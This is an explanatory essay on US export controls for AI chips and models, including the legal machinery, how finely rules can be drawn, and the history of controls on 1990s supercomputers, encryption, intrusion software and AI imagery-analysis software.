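# Export controls on AI chips and models, and whether they can become more granular

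## How US export controls work and what can make them finer

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to another country or to a foreign person. Modern US controls date from 1940, when Congress gave the President power over exports of military equipment. Congress extended that power to civilian goods during World War II and passed a comprehensive peacetime law in 1949 (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). AI falls under the controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The State Department runs a separate system for most weapons.

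AI chips and models are unusually dual-use. The same chip can suggest products for a shop, read scans for a hospital, or simulate a warhead for a weapons program. US officials acknowledge this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts the recommender systems of online retailers and social media companies from a new license requirement on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. Yet the Congressional Research Service (2020) described the US regime as assuming clear distinctions between military and civilian uses and users. With AI, officials have to base those distinctions on something other than the product.

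### What there is to control

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Data centers wire thousands of these chips together. Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can count them and smugglers can hide them. Owners can sell and ship them or rent them out. US rules rank chips mainly by speed, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP).

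To train a model, a developer starts with billions or trillions of arbitrary numbers, has the model predict a piece of text or an image, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A US regulation of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A chip that did 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about four months. So the number of chips a buyer can bring together matters as much as the speed of each one.

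A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as a large file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard disk. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so those models are called closed-weight.

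Running a model means using its fixed weights to compute answers to requests. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training, though the total adds up across millions of users. The same chips can do both, so a data center that runs a chatbot this month can train a new model next month, and customs officers would not be able to detect the change.

Most people who use AI have neither the chips nor the model weights. They rely on remote access, sending requests over a network and receiving answers. A remote customer can rent chips and train or run whatever it likes on them, or pay to use a finished model whose weights stay with the developer. Neither involves a shipment across a border, so both fit poorly into export control law, which was built around shipments. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*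 (2026), the bureau explained that cloud computing increasingly lets foreign customers use advanced US computing power remotely, including through data centers in third countries. For finished models, Woodward and Rogoyski report that US doctrine had not generally treated foreign use of an American software service as an export before June 2026, when the Commerce Department required licenses for two Anthropic models.

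### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs US export controls. Its predecessor kept lapsing, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the years from 1994 to 2018. The 2018 act has no expiration date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can change these rules quickly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect the day it was published and cites a section of the act that lets BIS skip the usual public comment.

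Under *Part 734* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the EAR cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and many foreign-made goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most restricted destinations. They exclude most software and information that its owner has published, including on a public website, without limits on passing it on. The weights of an open-weight model fit that description if their license sets no such limits. BIS may require a license for an item that is "subject to the EAR", but not every such item needs one.

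Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an export license depends first on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware, and computers that contain them are 4A090. Each entry gives a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or regional stability. BIS's *Part 742* explains these reasons. The exporter checks the reason against the destination country to see whether it needs a license. Ordinary goods not on the list get the catch-all label EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

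An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS treats a department that doesn't respond as having no objection. Disputes go through three levels of committee, the last made up of cabinet secretaries, and can reach the President. According to the Congressional Research Service, every step before the President's decision must be finished within 90 days of the application's registration, although requests for more information can pause the count.

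Officials decide license applications under the review policy attached to the control. They may judge each application on its facts, which is called case-by-case review, or refuse unless the applicant shows strong reasons to approve, which is called a presumption of denial. Two rules covering the same chips and countries can therefore have very different effects. License exceptions let an exporter ship without applying if it meets fixed conditions. One exception, for low-risk destinations, requires the foreign buyer to sign a statement accepting the terms.

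Other controls start from the buyer or the purpose instead of the item. BIS staff call them catch-all controls. According to Tongele, Johnson and colleagues in *EAR Part 744*, they require a license where the item and the country alone would not. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. An exporter can ship an office computer to most of the world without a license, but needs one if it knows the buyer will use the computer to design chemical weapons. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. The best-known example is the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies, people and addresses that a committee of several departments has tied to activities against US security or foreign policy. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts" to add an entry, so a listing always comes after the evidence.

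The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that BIS uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a precursor to a public rule. If a shipment is already in transit, the exporter may not proceed with it until it has the license.

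Two more rules broaden what counts as an "export". The first covers deemed exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In 2019, BIS reviewed 1,320 applications for deemed export licenses, about 4 percent of all license applications. About 44 percent of the deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

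The foreign direct product rule matters more for chips, because it covers goods that have never been in the United States. For example, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a buyer in Malaysia is subject to the EAR if it meets the technical description of a controlled AI chip and the factory made it with certain American technology or software, or with essential equipment that is itself a product of such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to every destination. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the code for model weights, but it kept this worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

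### Five dimensions of granularity

Granularity is how finely a rule separates what is allowed from what is barred. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and any conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding, that supports a weapons project. A rule can be coarse or fine along five dimensions: the first four of these facts (item, destination, user and use) and quantity.

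A rule can cover all computers, all chips above some speed, or one named product. Its destinations can range from a whole group of countries, such as Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo), to a single building. The users it covers can be every company headquartered in China or just one company, and it can bar all uses or only work on missiles. A rule can also set a quantity threshold, to treat a university that wants fifty chips differently from a buyer that wants fifty thousand. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets such a threshold at 12 million units of TPP, below which a data center may serve Chinese companies without triggering the new license requirement.

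A rule can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in another. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was narrow in the items it covered, naming just two models, but it applied to every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States.

Use is the dimension most closely tied to the danger, but it is also the hardest to observe. The EAR control a change of use or user within a foreign country, known as an in-country transfer, but someone has to notice the change. A chip that switches from ranking products to training a military model stays in the same rack and draws about the same power. So officials fall back on proxies, which are features they can observe, such as a chip's speed or the address of a company's headquarters.

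### Two kinds of error

Because a proxy matches the danger only roughly, every rule blocks some harmless trade and allows some harmful trade. Tightening a rule without making it finer usually stops more harmful trade but also blocks more harmless trade. A control can fail in both ways when foreign firms sell an equivalent product, because the adversary buys from them and the American seller loses the business. Since 1969, Congress has told officials to consider whether equivalent products are available abroad.

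An invented example shows what a finer rule can do. Suppose 100 firms in one country order chips. Ten supply a weapons program and the other 90 are harmless. Fifty-five firms order fast chips, including eight of the weapons suppliers. The other two weapons suppliers and three harmless firms order slow chips in bulk.

The coarse rule bars all fast chips to that country, which stops eight of the ten weapons suppliers and 47 of the 50 harmless firms. The finer rule requires a license for fast chips and for bulk orders of slow ones, and officials investigate the owners and customers of all 60 applicants. Suppose they recognize nine of the suppliers and wrongly refuse five harmless firms. The number of suppliers missed then falls from two to one, and the number of harmless firms stopped falls from 47 to five. But if the suppliers hide behind front companies and officials recognize only half of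 them, the finer rule misses five suppliers, three more than the coarse rule.

| Rule | Harmless orders barred | Harmful orders let through | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar all fast chips | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| License and investigate, nine in ten recognized | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| License and investigate, half recognized | 5 | 5 | 60 |

With these numbers, the finer rule makes fewer errors of both kinds only if investigators recognize more than eight of the ten harmful orders. If they recognize half, the finer rule spares 42 harmless orders but lets through three more harmful ones than the coarse rule does. The coarse rule is then better for anyone who thinks one harmful order outweighs more than 14 harmless ones. Many security officials would think so, and that is not unreasonable if the harm is a better missile. A coarse rule can therefore be sensible when investigators have poor information.

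Exporters can collect part of that information, and the November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. The US government can collect more through checks before it grants a license and visits after delivery, but its officials abroad need the host government's cooperation. When BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside its control, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which takes away license exceptions but does not supply the missing information.

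Buyers also adapt to the rules. Once the ten weapons suppliers learn that only fast chips are barred, they can all order slow chips in bulk, and the coarse rule stops none of them while still turning away the 47 harmless firms. The finer rule gives the suppliers a reason to set up front companies with clean owners. A proxy that worked on the day BIS published it may do little two years later. Judging any control on chips or models therefore requires knowing what its proxy was, whether anyone could check it, and how long it kept working after buyers and sellers adjusted.

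## Computers and encryption in the 1990s

US officials ranked computers by speed long before they worried about AI chips. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Commerce Department adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance in 1991. It was counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). People use fast computers to forecast the weather and design cars, but also to simulate nuclear explosions. Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, raised the same problem because banks and armies both need it. The government drew finer distinctions for both technologies in the second half of the 1990s and had lifted most licensing requirements by 2002.

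### Measuring a computer

Exporters calculated the MTOPS rating themselves, using a three-step method in *Computers* (1994), by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. They calculated how fast each processing unit could do arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the units into one figure. Chipmakers estimated for GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) that one 750-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon processor rated 1,750 MTOPS, two in the same machine rated 3,250, and eight rated 12,251, so each added processor counted for about 86 percent of the first.

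This proxy was attractive because a manufacturer could compute the rating from the design alone, without running a test or knowing anything about the buyer, and an official could check it before the machine left the factory.

In the 1994 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration also raised the threshold for defining a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500, after negotiating with Japan. Japan was the other main producer and had coordinated its supercomputer controls with the United States since 1984. American negotiators had wanted a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS.

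### The country tiers of 1996

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a larger reform, which took effect in January 1996 through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). One stated goal was to match the level of control to the risk at each destination. The new rule sorted countries into four tiers, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists how many were in each.

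Tier 1 covered 28 countries, mostly in Western Europe but also including Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand. They could buy any computer without a license. The 106 countries in tier 2, among them South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America, needed a license only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS, and officials generally granted it. Tier 4 was a near-total embargo on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

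For the 50 countries in Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, the rule depended on both the buyer and the computer's performance. Computers up to 2,000 MTOPS needed no license, while those above 7,000 needed one regardless of the buyer. Between those levels, only military buyers and those working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needed a license, and officials judged their applications case by case.

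The rule therefore set controls according to the item, destination, user and use. It also covered some remote access, since nationals of the seven tier 4 countries could not use a computer exported under the new general license "either physically or computationally". Certain commercial customers, however, only had to stop these nationals from programming it. BIS returned to country tiers in 2025, this time for AI chips.

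Commerce and Defense had commissioned a study from Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University, who concluded in 1995 that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Officials set the civilian limit accordingly. GAO found that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence for its conclusion and had not assessed what China or Russia could do with such machines, although that was part of its task. The team explained that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials also could not tell the auditors why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level that the Stanford team considered uncontrollable.

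Commerce approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 but 42 in fiscal year 1997. Recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period, even though the government had stopped counting machines below 2,000 MTOPS. Most of the machines went to tier 1 countries.

### Telling a civilian buyer from a military one

The two limits in tier 3 worked only if someone could tell whether a buyer was civilian or military. The 1996 rule gave that job to exporters, who did not have the information. GAO reported that industry and government officials thought companies could not reliably make this distinction in some tier 3 countries, particularly China. Some sellers did not know who their customers were. One company recorded the end use of several overseas sales as "resale".

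In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law over seventeen computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and it received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Congress had already reacted to unlicensed sales to Russian weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license.

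This was a clever compromise between free sale and licensing. It let the government use intelligence that no company had, and it delayed innocent sales by only ten days. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China. GAO's 1999 report found that 141 of the 4,092, or 3.4 percent, needed a license because of a possible link to the military or to weapons programs. Commerce called the figure misleading because it was based on license applications and agencies' objections. The figure does not show how many military buyers went unnoticed.

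Even a correct judgment on the day of sale did not guarantee how a computer would be used afterwards. The same act required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to tier 3. A visit could confirm that the computer was still in the building, but scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what it was doing and that the visiting officials had no computer training. Examining the computer's internal records was possible but costly and intrusive. Licenses could in principle require inspection of computer logs, visits at short notice or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. They said these checks were ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

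China allowed no such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. Four years later, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), Commerce still had more than 700 checks outstanding there because the Chinese government decided when they took place.

### Ordinary machines overtake the limits

Meanwhile, the speed limits were going out of date. The table tracks the main limit. Its first two rows give the definition of a supercomputer, and the rest give the speed above which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a license. The figures come from the 1994 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and the GAO reports.

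| Date of limit | MTOPS | Machine that overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1994 | 195 | PC with one 350 MHz Pentium II, by 1998 (408) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | PC with one 733 MHz Pentium III, October 1999 (1,710) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Server with eight 550 MHz Pentium III Xeons, 1999 (8,983) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Four-processor computer expected in late 2000 (about 24,000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same four-processor computer |
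| August 2000 | 28,000 | Cluster of off-the-shelf parts, built by May 1999 (about 70,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Unisys server with 32 Itanium processors, 2002 (nearly 190,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Clusters, according to some Defense officials; others disagreed |

The limit for military buyers became outdated even faster. It stood at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000, when it rose to 6,500. By October 1999 a single AMD Athlon processor was rated at 2,130, so a Chinese army office needed a license to buy an ordinary desktop computer. Buyers could also import the parts. Under the 1999 rules, American firms could ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian users in China and Russia, and the other components of four- and eight-processor machines were mostly uncontrolled.

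Clustering weakened the controls more than any single chip did. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share one large task over a fast network. By simple addition, 41 of the Pentium III machines in the table would reach 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000, and none of them would need a license for a civilian buyer. A cluster's actual performance is lower than this total because it loses time passing data between machines. But the hardware and software for linking computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and universities around the world taught the programming. The Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country, had already built a cluster. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

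GAO concluded in its 2000 report that the whole control system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines, and that MTOPS had become a poor measure of even a single machine's performance. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly it could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. By 1997 experts had found computers whose real performance differed from their rating by a factor of two.

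The auditors collected twelve ideas for improving the controls, none of which officials had properly assessed. Several have returned in the debate over AI chips. One was to count processors instead of operations. Another was to rate a machine by the most powerful configuration its owner could later give it, which would have caught buyers who ordered a machine with few processors and added more afterwards. A third was to attach a monitoring device that would report back to the United States. Government experts replied that an unsupervised owner could tamper with the device, that honest foreign customers might stop buying American computers, and that monitoring would not reveal what the machine was being used for.

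A new measure finally arrived in April 2006, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). This was adjusted peak performance, counted in weighted teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. (Floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part.) For each processor, the exporter multiplies the operations it performs per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second and by a weight, then adds up the results:

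adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (operations per cycle × cycles per second × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. An ordinary processor that does four operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second performs 10 billion operations a second, which counts as 0.003 weighted teraflops. A vector processor of the same raw speed counts as 0.009. The formula therefore gave higher scores to the rare machines that a buyer could not easily replicate by combining PCs.

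The President told Congress that the formula was more accurate than MTOPS and easier to calculate, according to GAO (2006). It was a finer proxy, but it still measured theoretical speed, as TPP does for AI chips today, and its threshold still had to be raised regularly. In June 2016, the President sent Congress a report on another increase, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

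### Encryption: from munition to mass-market product

The government at first controlled encryption much more strictly, treating it as a weapon. In June 1992 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sent the State Department the source code (the form of a program that people write and read) of an encryption program he called Snuffle, along with papers explaining it. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the department decided that Snuffle was a "defense article" on the US Munitions List and that Bernstein needed a license to export it.

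On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved export controls on nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which published its first rules on December 30. Encryption came under the dual-use system but kept its own reason for control and its own licensing policies. In September 1998, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration revised the rules. Its *Encryption Items* (1998) introduced new policies for some general-purpose products with no built-in way for a third party to recover the key.

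Until 2000, the export rules for encryption also depended on the length of the key. An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and someone without it can try every possible string. Each extra digit doubles the work, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-digit keys as 40-digit keys. Key length was as easy to check as a computer's MTOPS rating, and limits based on it had the same weakness. Computers got faster each year and could try more keys, so criminals would eventually be able to break any key short enough for an intelligence agency to break. The limit also most affected honest customers, who wanted the strongest protection they could get for payments and medical records.

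Commerce stopped using this proxy in January 2000. Companies could now export products of any key length to any non-government user after a government technical review, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). They could ship 30 days after submitting a product for review. They could also export "retail" products, those widely available on the market, to foreign governments, according to the Bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). Exports to the seven countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism remained barred.

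The resulting permission is License Exception ENC. In October 2000, Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration issued *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which removed both the waiting period and the distinction between government and private users for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Poland. The distinction still applied elsewhere. The law firm GW Thompson Law describes a later version of the rules in which exporters classified many products themselves, but BIS still had to review customized products and "network infrastructure", the equipment that carries other people's traffic. Those products could not count as mass-market, and sellers needed a license to supply them to government users in most countries. In the firm's reading, the encryption controls no longer covered products that used encryption only to check passwords.

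So the government stopped regulating a product by the strength of its encryption and instead considered how widely it sold, what it did in a network and whether a government was buying it. A company could answer the first two questions once for each product, without investigating the millions of customers who downloaded it.

### Source code as speech

Bernstein, meanwhile, had sued, arguing that source code is how mathematicians explain their ideas to one another, so the government could not require a license before he published it. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. That December it struck down the State Department's licensing of encryption software as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. By then the President had moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein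 amended his complaint to challenge the new rules. He won again in August 1997.

The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that judgment in 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion held that encryption software counts as expression when it is source code of the kind cryptographers use in their work. That wording limited the holding to code that researchers write for one another and excluded the compiled programs that customers buy and run. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, so it never became binding precedent.

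Even so, the case exposed a difficulty that computer controls had never had, because a license requirement for source code can delay a lecture or a scientific paper rather than a shipment of mainframes. The White House announced its new encryption policy in September of the same year. It is hard to establish whether the lawsuit helped bring about the change, because the government was also trying to simplify exports for software companies.

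### Learning or retreat?

One can read this history as officials learning from each rule as they wrote the next. They began with a single speed threshold for supercomputers, then added country tiers and a distinction between users. Congress repaired the weakest part by requiring ten days' notice. For encryption, officials replaced key length with features that better matched their concerns, and in 2006 they adopted a better formula for computers.

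The history of computer controls is evidence against this account, because the fine distinctions came first and then disappeared. In August 2000 the government abolished the separate military limit in tier 3, and in January 2001 it merged tier 2 into tier 1. That left a single speed limit, which the government kept raising. It chose 28,000 MTOPS because it expected a 26,000 MTOPS machine on the market within months. The increase to 190,000 followed a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, and Defense officials told GAO that the market and their sense of what they could control had determined the level. Machines at or below that speed met 98 percent of the Pentagon's own computing needs, so few military uses required a machine fast enough to be controlled.

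The usual defense of such increases is foreign availability, the idea that a control is useless when an adversary can buy an equivalent product elsewhere. The law of the time defined this fairly strictly, requiring foreign sources to offer goods of comparable quality, without restriction and in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

The argument was weak by that definition. In 1998 GAO found that American firms dominated the world market and that their few competitors were based in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had their own export controls. China, India and Russia built small numbers of machines rated at around 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, partly from American chips. China claimed 13,000 MTOPS for its newest machine, but US officials could not confirm this. Commerce answered that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea, and that what mattered was whether a product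 was so common worldwide that nobody could track it. This was a different argument, and a stronger one for desktop processors, which companies made by the tens of thousands each month, though these were largely American products. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

The government relaxed controls on the most powerful computers more than the evidence justified. The President justified the 2002 increase in the licensing threshold by naming ten companies that he said would soon be selling 32-processor servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making one. Licensing also placed little burden on the industry. In 2001 exporters filed just 16 applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved 15, including six for China.

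The State Department conceded gaps in the analysis but insisted that clusters had made high-performance computing impossible to control, and noted that Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving from mainframes to clusters. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. State was probably right about where the technology was heading, but too early in treating the change as complete. Licensing the largest machines for a few more years would have imposed little burden and would at least have kept a record of who was buying them.

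Encryption controls partly fit the pattern of retreat, since the government abandoned limits on strength for nearly everyone. Foreign availability was also a stronger argument against controlling encryption than against controlling computers, because a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent program from published mathematics without any American parts. Yet the rules for encryption kept their fine distinctions between products and between buyers. Officials could examine a product before its first sale and see whether it was a retail program or equipment for a national telephone network, and a foreign ministry usually buys in its own name. The distinction between civilian and military computer buyers depended on how they used a machine after delivery, which inspectors could not see even when China let them into the room.

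## Attempts to control software by what it does, 2013 to 2021

From 2013, governments tried to sort other software by kind, as the United States had done with encryption products, and wrote controls based on what a program does. A program's function is more closely related to the danger than a processor's speed, but it is still a proxy because attackers and defenders often need the same function.

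### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Members include Russia, the United States and most of Europe. They change the lists by consensus at a meeting each December, and each member then writes the changes into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for breaking into computers and equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The campaign group Privacy International, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, says the break-in tools are popularly known as spyware or "state trojans".

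The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American proposal for carrying out the decision, defined intrusion software by two criteria. The software had to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The entry covered the systems that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop such software, but not the software itself. So a traveler whose phone carried someone else's spyware would not need a license to cross a border.

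BIS proposed to require a license for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It said the entry covered unpublished research on how to exploit a computer's flaws, as well as penetration-testing products, which security staff use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. Officials would deny applications by default for any product with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet had a chance to fix.

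The proposal received almost 300 comments, many of them objections that the entry covered far more than its drafters intended, put a heavy licensing burden on ordinary security work and could cripple research. For example, a researcher in Texas who finds a flaw in a German company's software has to show the company how an attack works to get the flaw fixed. Under the proposal, that explanation could have needed a license, and so could showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Attackers who had found the same flaw could have used it while the researcher waited for a license.

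Better technical drafting could solve only part of this problem, because a hired tester and a thief can run the same program against the same network. The tester has the owner's permission, but nothing in the code shows that.

The United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entry rather than amend its own proposal. In December 2017 the members replaced "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". They also excluded basic software updaters and technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. BIS added the revised entry to US rules with *Information Security Controls: Cybersecurity Items* (2021), published that October. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

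The 2021 rule created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), whose terms depend on the user and the use. It relies on Country Group D, a list of countries that are under a US arms embargo or raise concerns about security or weapons proliferation. The table shows how ACE treats a controlled intrusion tool.

| Customer | Can the seller use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Any customer in Japan | Yes |
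| Private company in Israel | Yes |
| Israeli government | Only for the national incident response team, to handle or investigate attacks or report flaws |
| Privately owned bank or insurer in China | Yes |
| Other private company in China | Only to report a flaw or respond to an attack |
| Chinese government, or anyone acting for it | No |
| Anyone in Iran | No |

A "yes" in the table no longer applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. This condition finally wrote into the rule what separates a tester from a thief, which is the owner's permission. ACE also let most foreign nationals working in the United States see controlled technology, unless they were acting for a government in Group D.

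This approach made the rule complex. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and expected it to be useful for only a narrow subset of exports. But BIS estimated that under the new product codes 1,010 shipments a year would qualify for ACE and 50 would need a license, which suggests broader use. Under the existing codes that the rule amended, 120 of the 980 shipments in 2020 had gone to countries where a license would now be necessary.

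BIS put the yearly cost of the 170 extra applications at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied in its final rule of May 2022 that nobody had offered a better number. The commenter was surely right, because the figure covers about half an hour of form-filling per application and nothing for working out whether a customer qualifies. Another commenter warned that companies would have to check whether independent researchers had government ties before discussing flaws with them. BIS agreed that some companies would have to, but kept the requirement because a Group D government could otherwise get the tools through a contractor.

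The final rule also closed a loophole in the encryption rules. A seller could have added encryption to an intrusion tool, reclassified it as an encryption product and exported it under License Exception ENC, which had no condition about the owner's permission. BIS added the same condition to ENC. These figures don't measure how much spyware the rule stopped, but the rule did spare most of the security work that the 2015 proposal would have covered.

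### The 2018 list of emerging technologies

While the intrusion rule was still unfinished, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the Commerce Department to control the much broader category of "emerging and foundational technologies" important to national security. In *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published on November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to identify them.

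The notice included a list of categories that it described as representative. The law firm Sidley (2018) counted 14, from biotechnology and hypersonics to brain-computer interfaces. One was AI and machine learning, which included neural networks and deep learning as well as evolutionary and genetic computation, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2018). A license requirement for "neural networks and deep learning" would have been very broad, because the term covers nearly every AI product that companies now sell, from spam filters to chatbots.

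BIS was looking within these categories only for specific technologies that it could control effectively without too much harm to American industry. But the list alarmed people in the field, and BIS extended the deadline for comments to January 10, 2019.

On that last day Jason Matheny, director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, submitted *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019). Matheny argued that AI software was a poor target for controls because people can easily copy or steal it and lawyers cannot define it precisely. A complete control would have to list principles, algorithms, model designs, weights and datasets. Under a vague one, conscientious researchers would share too little while the "brazen" exploited the ambiguity. Deemed exports added to the problem, since more than half of Silicon Valley's technology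 workers were immigrants. He did support narrow controls on AI products for surveillance and censorship.

No general control on AI algorithms followed. This is probably largely because the notice required controls to be effective, and researchers had already published most of the important algorithms. Published work is outside the EAR, so a license requirement for deep learning would not have covered textbooks or free code, only the unpublished work of companies and laboratories. Even the 2025 control on model weights did not extend to algorithms in general.

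### Software for reading satellite images

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling one very narrow kind of AI software. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that finds patterns in images, to analyze pictures and three-dimensional maps of the Earth's surface. Intelligence agencies want such programs because satellites take far more pictures than analysts can look at.

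A program fell under the control only if it did four things:

- It "provides a graphical user interface that enables the user to identify objects" in the images, so that the user can collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
- It adjusts the scale, color and rotation of the positive examples so that they resemble one another.
- It trains the network on both sets of examples.
- It finds new objects by "matching the rotational pattern" of the examples. This helps because a truck seen from above can point in any direction.

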